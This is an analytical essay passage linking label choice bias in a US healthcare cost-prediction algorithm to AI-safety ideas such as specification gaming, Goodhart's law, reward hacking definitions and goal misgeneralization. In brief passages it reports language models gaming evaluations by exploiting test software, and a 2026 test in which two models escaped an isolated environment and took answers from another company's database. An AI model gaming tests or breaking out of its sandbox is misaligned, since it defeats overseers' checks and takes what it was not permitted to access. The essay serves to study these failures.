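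By then the team was using a credit score as a proxy for a dealer's decision, and that decision as a proxy for the quality of a lead. Each substitution would have changed who benefited. Predicting dealers' decisions would have repeated their past preferences, while a cut-off at 500 would have excluded people with lower scores whom dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas found that the team did not explicitly discuss these ethical consequences, and that the available data and the price of more data shaped its choices. The cost label probably has a similar history. Insurance claims record costs in detail, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

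Passi and Barocas list three ways the choice of what to predict can disadvantage a group. The predicted quality may be unevenly distributed across groups, the data may measure it less accurately for one group, or it may be harder to predict for one group. The healthcare algorithm is mainly an example of the second. Bills record costs correctly, but they measure Black patients' needs less accurately. Routine testing misses this kind of error because the test data use the same label as the training data.

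*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) approaches the problem through the social sciences, where researchers often study constructs, which are things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Health need is a construct, and cost is one way to measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. The paper divides construct validity into seven aspects, and cost does badly on four of them.

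| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measurement cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Cost reflects access to care as well as health |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up other concepts? | Cost varies with race among equally sick patients |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the concept nor the measurement? | Black and White patients with similar predicted costs differ in health |
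| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sick Black patients lose places to healthier White patients |

The other aspects are face validity (whether the measurements look plausible), convergent validity (whether they agree with established measures) and hypothesis validity (whether they support what researchers already believe about the concept). Cost looks plausible and correlates strongly with illness, which helps explain why it seemed reasonable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to assess language models that grade other models' answers.

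Black patients were overrepresented among those selected for the program, making up 18% of that group but only about 12% of the sample. The 18% figure is therefore weaker evidence of poor discriminant validity than Jacobs and Wallach suggest. The bias becomes visible only in a comparison of patients' health.

Wang and colleagues use the term target-construct mismatch for a difference between the variable a model predicts (the target) and the decision-maker's goal (the construct). They examined eight systems that predict people's futures and guide decisions about them. One is COMPAS, which courts use to assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its target is whether the defendant is arrested again or misses a court date. Wang and colleagues consider such mismatches hard to fix with better technology and would treat such systems as illegitimate unless the developer can justify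 them. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that label biases are fixable.

Who is right probably depends on what the records contain. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results that reflected need better than cost did, and predicting those instead made a large difference. Courts have records of arrests but no complete record of crimes, so the developer of a court algorithm may have no better label.

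The same fault has other names. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), for instance, uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for the known problems with proxy labels. A literature search for only one of these terms will miss relevant work, an instance of the jangle fallacy within a single field.

### Label choice bias and other causes of bias

Label choice bias is unequal treatment of groups that arises because the label departs from the intended goal by different amounts for different groups. If cost understated every patient's needs by the same amount, the ranking of patients would stay the same and the bias would not arise. Jacobs and Wallach give an everyday example of an error that differs between groups. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so a ranking based on those figures would place men too high.

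*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes label choice bias from bias due to unrepresentative data. Its example of the latter is the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin and uses an algorithm to estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Blood oxygen is the right thing to estimate, but the device performed poorly for Black patients, probably because its developers had relied mostly on data from White patients. Data from more Black patients could fix that problem, but in the healthcare algorithm such data would only improve the predictions of Black patients' costs.

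Label choice bias is also harder to detect than a pulse oximeter's error. Comparing the oximeter's readings with patients' true blood oxygen, group by group, reveals the error. The equivalent check on the healthcare algorithm compares predicted with actual costs, and the algorithm passes. To find label choice bias, someone has to state the intended goal and compare the scores with a measure of that goal. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues liken algorithms to a genie that grants wishes too literally, which is close to what AI safety researchers call specification gaming.

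The healthcare algorithm discriminated without using race as an input. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues add that race may help a model predict a correct label more accurately, but that a model trained on a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. The second claim needs qualifying, because the simple model found more high-need patients than the complex one, though both were trained on the same cost label. The choice of inputs can change how much harm a biased label does, even if removing race does not solve the problem.

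Whether a label is bad depends on the goal. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers want to identify expensive patients to reduce total spending. For them, cost is the right label. The care programs did aim partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. But the programs work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system concerned only with savings would therefore have had reason to consider predicting avoidable costs instead.

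### Later evidence

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern beyond a single hospital, in US survey data from 2015 and 2016. Among the people with the highest spending, Black people had slightly higher costs than White people but were considerably sicker.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found label choice bias far more often than bias from unrepresentative data in their work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies. These organizations had chosen to work with them, so the finding may not hold for algorithms in general. In one case, a system ranked emergency patients by urgency based partly on how many resources they would probably use, which varies with race and insurance even among equally urgent cases. In another, a model for scheduling clinic appointments learned from all missed appointments, including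 those that patients missed because they couldn't get there.

In February 2024, Obermeyer told the US Senate in written testimony (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*) that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He said the same bias affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, who also receive less care than they need. He proposed that public programs such as Medicare should require developers to disclose what their algorithms predict and test those predictions on independent data.

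The most recent analysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), complicates the explanation of the racial gap. It converted the cost-based scores in the study's synthetic data into predictions of chronic illness, grouped patients who were similar in the characteristics that predict illness, and checked the errors in each group. The predictions were about right overall, but too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in that third. Predictions there were too low for both Black and White patients, but a gap between the two also remained.

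The racial gap has at least two parts. First, a cost-based score underestimates very sick people of any race, and a larger share of Black patients are very sick. Second, the score underestimates Black patients more than similar White patients, which is closer to label choice bias in the strict sense. Training on illness instead of cost could reduce both parts, so the manufacturer's 84% reduction does not show how much each contributed.

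## Specification gaming, and whether the healthcare algorithm is a case of it

AI safety researchers cite the healthcare algorithm as an example of the failures they study. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) presents it as "proxy gaming", a near-synonym of specification gaming, alongside a video-game boat that scored points by going in circles. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists it among cases of harmful specification gaming by deployed systems. Whether the algorithm is a case of specification gaming depends on which definition is used.

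### The boat race

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to train a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

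In another example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the stated objective, not to the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. A better learning algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate way to exploit the objective that a poorer one would miss.

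Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. Hadshar notes that most clear examples come from games and other toy settings. A list of examples also can't show how often the problem occurs. Pan and colleagues came closer to measuring that in 2022, when they deliberately wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

More recent cases involve language models. METR, which evaluates AI models, has described leading models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that these cases come from particular tasks and setups, so they are not estimates of how common the behaviour is. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* recounts a 2026 test of hacking ability at OpenAI in which two models broke out of their isolated test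 environment and took the solutions from another company's database instead of working them out. This incident doesn't show how common the behaviour is either, but it does show what current models can do to get a good score.

### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Researchers in both fields start from the same two maxims, both from 1975. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The management scholar Steven Kerr published an article titled *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*.

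Goodhart's law is a standard reference in AI safety, but *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also applies it to harm that metrics have done to real people. Two of the researchers behind the healthcare study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, adapt Kerr's title in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). They argue that an algorithm trained to predict a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely.

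Their title replaces "rewarding" with "predicting", which matters because people rewarded for A can act to produce more of it, while predicting A does not by itself increase it. The boat raised its score through its own actions, whereas the healthcare algorithm only forecast costs that other people's decisions would create.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four kinds. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

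| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high values of the proxy also chooses large errors | A basketball team drafts players by height alone |
| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal | A teacher raises students' grades |
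| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, the cases with the highest proxy values will tend to have both high goal values and large positive noise, so their goal values will on average be lower than the proxy suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about, and that any definition broad enough to include it covers a great deal.

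The boat is closest to the causal and adversarial kinds, because it raised its score through actions that did not help it finish the race. The healthcare algorithm fits a variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the proxy has several causes and the goal is related to only some of them. Here the proxy is cost, which depends on both illness and access to care. Access varies with patients' race, so the errors do not cancel out within each racial group. If access varied randomly, it would only increase the regressional error.

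Ulurmak and Kurban warn against classifying a failure as one of the four kinds by its symptoms, without evidence of the mechanism. Obermeyer and colleagues provided that evidence for the healthcare algorithm when they found lower spending on Black patients than on White patients with the same conditions.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let G(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns, and P(π) the average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

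P(π) < P(π′) and G(π) > G(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would then increase the proxy and make the real outcome worse.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the points are an unhackable proxy for what the owner values, because no change in which rooms it cleans would earn more points but leave the owner worse off. If only the attic earns a point, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

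Very few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Other unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this result for finite sets. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line.

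Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if there are any two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite ways, even policies that training would almost never reach. For instance, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy might therefore never lead to hacking.

### Proxies that stop correlating

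Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a system against a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy leads to. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

G(π) < G(base).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

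In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

They tested the definition in five settings. The table gives the true reward in each, where higher is better. The penalty discourages the system from entering situations that are unusual under the base policy.

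| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy plus penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

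In every case, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better. The penalty column somewhat overstates the practical benefit, since it shows results for the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

The insulin setting resembles the healthcare algorithm most. The true reward reflects a simulated diabetes patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Unlike the healthcare algorithm, the system chooses the dose, so it can save money by giving less insulin, which pushes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

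### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, the omitted attributes end up as low as they can go.

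In one of their examples, the designer of a social media feed values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best solution is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality would produce about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

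Their main theorem covers worse cases, where the loss has no limit. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.

The healthcare program also has a limited resource, since a place given to one patient can't go to another. But the damage is limited because the cost label gives too little weight to the illness of people who receive less care, rather than leaving it out completely.

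### A worked example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B are equally large and equally sick. In both groups, need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most people need little care and a few need a lot. The share of people whose need exceeds x is e^(−x). Group A generates 1 unit of cost per unit of need, but group B generates only 0.75 because its members get less care. These numbers are invented, and real costs vary for many other reasons.

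A program admits everyone whose cost exceeds a cut-off c. A member of A gets in with a need above c, while a member of B must have a need above c/0.75, or 4c/3. Group B's share of the places is therefore

e^(−4c/3) / (e^(−c) + e^(−4c/3)) = 1 / (1 + e^(c/3)).

| Cost cut-off | People admitted | B's share of places | Mean need if chosen by cost | Mean need if the same number are chosen by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
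| 0.5 | 56.0% | 45.8% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1.5 | 17.9% | 37.8% | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 26.9% | 4.27 | 4.38 |
| 6 | 0.14% | 11.9% | 7.24 | 7.57 |

Choosing by need would give B half the places at every cut-off. A cut-off of 3 admits 3.4% of people, close to the top 3% that the real program considered automatically. At that cut-off, B gets 46% fewer places than it would if the program chose by need, but the mean need of those admitted is only 2.5% lower. The mean barely changes because the people who gain places are almost as sick as those who lose them. Members of A with needs between 3 and 3.38 replace members of B with needs between 3.38 and 4. As the cut-off rises, B's share of places falls toward zero, but the loss in mean need never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

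In the real data, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, so their share of the places was higher than their share of the population. The example makes the groups equally sick to isolate the effect of cost.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimization of a proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. If the goal is to admit people with high needs, neither form applies here, since mean need keeps rising with the cut-off. If the goal is also to treat equally sick people equally, raising the cut-off is harmful. A member of B is 85% as likely to be admitted as a member of A at a cut-off of 0.5, but only 37% as likely at a cut-off of 3.

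### What each definition implies

Under the loose definition from Krakovna and colleagues, the example is specification gaming. The program admits the most expensive people, as its objective requires, rather than the people with the greatest needs. Someone who cared only about average need might disagree, because the program comes within 2.5% of the best possible result on that measure.

Cost is a hackable proxy under the definition from Skalse and colleagues. If the number of places stays the same as at a cut-off of 3, selecting by cost instead of need raises the mean cost of those admitted from 3.83 to 3.93 and lowers their mean need from 4.38 to 4.27. But almost any proxy is hackable in this sense, surely including the manufacturer's improved label, so meeting the definition doesn't tell us much.

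Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether selection by cost is reward hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. If the base policy is a lottery, selection by cost is not reward hacking, because patients admitted by lottery would have a mean need of 1, far below the 4.27 for those selected by cost. Cost is also an excellent proxy by their standard, because its correlation with need across the whole population is 0.98.

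They prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy. In this example, it can be written as

(gain in need) / σ(need) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in cost) / σ(cost) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where r is the correlation, σ is a standard deviation across the population, and χ² measures how much the people admitted differ from a random sample. With r = 0.98 and χ² = 28.4, the theorem guarantees that selection by cost raises mean need by at least 2.42 compared with a lottery. The actual gain is 3.27. But the guarantee applies only to the average and says nothing about how the places are divided between A and B.

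Group B as a whole does better under selection by cost than under a lottery, measured by how much of its need the program serves. Per place in the program, selection by cost serves 1.34 units of B's need, compared with 0.5 under a lottery and 2.19 under selection by need. B gets fewer places than in a lottery, but they go to much sicker people.

If the program had previously chosen people by need, switching to cost would count as reward hacking, since 4.27 is less than 4.38. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the healthcare study as evidence that reward hacking causes real-world harm. Under their definition, the study supports that claim only if the hospital's alternative would have served more need than the algorithm did.

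### No search for loopholes

The boat's training process tried many actions and reinforced those that earned points, which led the boat to a part of the game where earning points no longer meant making progress. The cars in the traffic simulator likewise ended up in situations that rarely occur in normal driving. In both cases, the proxy worked until the system's own behaviour made it fail.

The healthcare algorithm had no such influence. It could not change the costs it predicted, and training it did not change the patients. The mismatch between cost and illness was already in the hospital's records. Obermeyer and colleagues could have found it by comparing the bills of equally sick patients, even if nobody had trained an algorithm.

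The program did still optimize something, because it selected patients with a cut-off on a score, which is the form of selection pressure that Manheim and Garrabrant start from. In the worked example, a stricter cut-off makes B's disadvantage worse. But a cut-off only chooses among existing patients, which limits how bad the result can be. A system that acts can create new cases that score well on the proxy and badly on the goal.

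The difference would matter if a similar algorithm could approve or refuse treatments and was rewarded for accurate cost predictions. It could then learn to refuse care to a patient who was about to become more expensive than predicted. That would be adversarial Goodhart, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes as a system actively manipulating the proxy.

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) sets aside two kinds of system as "more basic failures of system design": those that learn unacceptable behaviour from unexpectedly biased training data, and those whose designers did not try to optimize for fairness. This might exclude the healthcare algorithm, which fits the second description because its developers optimized only for accurate cost predictions. But the algorithm also relied on a proxy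 with an ignored additional cause, a kind of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant include in their account of Goodhart's law, so it can be a basic failure and still fall under that account.

### Whether the buyers wanted low costs

An objective differs from the intended goal only if the buyer intended something else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats an AI system as misaligned if its reward function differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans". If patients count as relevant humans, the healthcare algorithm's cost label was misaligned regardless of what the buyers wanted.

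Under a narrower definition that considers only the buyer's wishes, whether the algorithm is a case of specification gaming could depend on the buyer. If an insurer wanted a list of expensive patients, the algorithm provided one, so the specification did not fail. The patients who missed out did so because their interests conflicted with the insurer's.

Most buyers probably wanted more than that, given the purpose of the care programs. The manufacturer also helped design a label that includes health, which would have been strange if cost had been the goal all along.

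Krakovna and colleagues assume a designer who would want to correct the objective after seeing the result. That assumption fits the boat, because nobody benefited from its circles. But some buyers of the healthcare algorithm may benefit from the cost label, or at least lose nothing by it, so they have little reason to pay for a better one.

### The three tests

For the structure test, the table matches the parts of the two failures.

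| Part | Boat race | Healthcare algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Finish the race quickly | Help the patients with the greatest needs |
| Proxy | Points | Future cost |
| What else raises the proxy | Targets that reappear | Better access to care |
| What favours high values of the proxy | Training | The hospital's cut-off |
| What the system does to raise the proxy | Goes in circles | Nothing |
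| Groups for whom the proxy differs | None | Black and White patients |

The first four parts correspond and the last two don't. The structures are therefore partly the same.

The intervention test gives a clear result for two remedies. The first, replacing the proxy, works in both the ethics case and the safety case. The manufacturer's new label removed most of the excess illness among Black patients, and Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated systems outperformed the base policy whenever they were trained on the true reward. Those simulations did not include the boat, for which OpenAI only suggested remedies such as human demonstrations and feedback.

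Limiting optimization works in the simulators but not in the two-group example. Suppose the program has as many places as at a cut-off of 3, but fills half of them by cost and half by lottery, which keeps it closer to a random base policy. The cut-off for the places filled by cost then rises to about 3.64. B's share of all places rises from 26.9% to about 36.5%, but mean need falls from 4.27 to about 2.96. The program also serves less of B's need, 0.92 units per place instead of 1.34. In this example, average need rises with cost at every level of cost, so weakening the ranking by cost always lowers the need that the program serves.

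Stronger optimization worsens both specification gaming and the healthcare algorithm's failure, but in different ways. Hadshar cites experiments in which more capable agents with a misspecified goal strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes very suddenly. Selecting patients more strictly by cost hurts group B gradually, and average need never collapses. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, a complex cost model found fewer high-need patients than a simple one, which suggests that better predictions of the wrong label can also do harm. But one comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general pattern.

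The healthcare algorithm is a case of specification gaming in the loose sense, and its mechanism is partly the same as the boat's, since replacing the proxy is a remedy for both. It is not reward hacking, because it learned from labels instead of a reward and never searched for ways to raise its score. Remedies that restrain such a search would therefore not correct the algorithm, and a hospital that adopted them would probably help fewer of its sickest patients.

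## Biased training data and goal misgeneralization

The healthcare algorithm and the racing boat both had a faulty objective. A system with the right objective can also fail because of what it learns from its training examples. AI ethics researchers often blame such failures on biased training data, and AI safety researchers call some of them goal misgeneralization. But "biased data" can mean at least three things, and only one of them works like goal misgeneralization.

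### Three meanings of "biased data"

Training data may contain too few examples of a group. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries. One program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two common collections of face photographs, so the programs had probably learned from few darker-skinned women. Scarcity may not explain all the errors, however, because another of the programs misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. It may have learned to treat dark skin as a sign that a face was male.

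The data may also be an accurate record of unfair decisions. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool to rate job applicants, based on ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon corrected for that word but couldn't rule out other forms of discrimination, and it eventually abandoned the project. If the tool learned from Amazon's past hiring, it may have accurately reflected the company's preference for men, and more records of the same kind would only have made it reproduce that preference more closely.

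Finally, the data may contain a misleading correlation that a model learns as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its simplest example, a neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right, so the training pictures gave no evidence that shape mattered rather than position. The network learned the positions, and when the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing.

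A real example is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

Geirhos and colleagues also count high error rates on minority faces and a résumé screener that favoured men as shortcuts, which seems too broad. The pneumonia model's answers were wrong when checked against the same kind of label it was trained on, which recorded whether patients had pneumonia. A screener that copies biased managers, by contrast, gives answers that match its labels, and a program trained on too few minority faces may not have learned any rule that works for them.

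### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Shortcuts can involve a patient's age, sex or race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any abnormality. They compared six training methods, including some designed to remove shortcuts or to treat groups more equally.

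To find out what the models had learned about patients, the researchers froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex and race from them. The features contained a lot of information about all three. Models whose features contained more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. In models that looked for the absence of abnormalities, the correlation for age was 0.82. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

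This doesn't prove that the models used age as a shortcut. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model can encode a patient's age without using it in its prediction. And when a disease is more common in some groups than in others, even a well-calibrated model makes different kinds of errors in different groups. But methods that target shortcuts closed gaps on the Boston data with little loss of accuracy. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and two of the methods could eliminate that difference. Removing all information about a group is not always right, however, because sex and age are real causes of some diseases.

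The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models that were most accurate in Boston were generally also the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relationship was positive but weak.

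In one case, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. On average, choosing a model whose features revealed little about patients' demographics led to fairer results at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups in the original data.

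Accuracy can also drop at new hospitals, even if the ranking of models stays the same. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on data from outside the institution that developed them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still dodged the obstacles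 and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had learned something like "go right" rather than "get the coin".

The program still picked up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

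To identify the program's goal more precisely, Langosco and colleagues let it walk through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and continued to the right each time. But the part of the program that estimates future points gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the program had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

They define goal misgeneralization as a case where a system earns little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the observed behaviour τ. One is that the system is an agent that pursues some reward, and the other is that it is a device that follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. The system counts as goal-directed if, on average,

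p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device).

In a small grid world, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a program that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 to one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term so that it also covers systems without a reward. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in a new situation with a little extra tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

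In their main example, a program in a three-dimensional world earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to follow a partner that did so. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The program followed that partner too, and kept losing points even though its score was part of its input. It did far worse than a program that moved at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability because it no longer did anything coherent.

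### Incorrect and underspecified feedback

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish two ways a system can end up with an unintended goal. Specification gaming results from incorrect feedback, while goal misgeneralization results from feedback that is correct but consistent with several goals. AI safety researchers often call these problems outer and inner misalignment.

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing an incorrect training signal from goal misgeneralization by applying the signal to the system's behaviour in the new situation. If the behaviour still scores well, the signal was incorrect. If it scores badly, the signal was right and the system learned something else from it. The boat that went in circles kept earning points, so its signal was incorrect. The CoinRun program missed points, and the pneumonia model would have scored badly at new hospitals. A hiring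 tool that reproduces a company's prejudice would score well, at least as long as the company's managers keep their preferences.

Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from incorrect training feedback requires knowing what the training signal rewarded, which can be hard even for the people who built the system. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when the answer is harmful because most of its training questions were innocent, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful answers like this one, the feedback was incorrect. Shah and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right.

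The terminology is also inconsistent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an incorrectly specified goal as often "due to under-specification", but Shah and colleagues use "underspecified" for feedback that is correct. A reader who knows only one use could easily confuse the two problems.

Google DeepMind's later safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses "misalignment" only for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. If the system doesn't realize it is causing harm, the plan calls the harm a mistake. For example, a system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The plan recommends ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing and gradual deployment, and leaves them out of its main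 strategy. Most of the errors in this section's X-ray and face-recognition examples would count as mistakes, even where they arose from training in a similar way to the CoinRun error.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization have a common structure. Let f be the intended rule, g another rule, and R(f) and R(g) their average errors on cases like those in training. Trouble is possible when

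R(f) ≈ R(g), but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some cases x that occur in use.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many rules that score about equally well on cases like those in the training data. The score then doesn't determine which rule is learned, so the outcome depends on chance and on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its other tendencies, such as a preference for simple rules. In CoinRun, for instance, "go right" was probably easier to learn than "find the coin".

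Shah and colleagues show that this can happen even without a neural network. In their example, an assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how much she cares about price, stops and night flights. Alice once chose the first flight in the table over the other two. The columns show each flight's score under her real preferences and under the preferences the assistant inferred.

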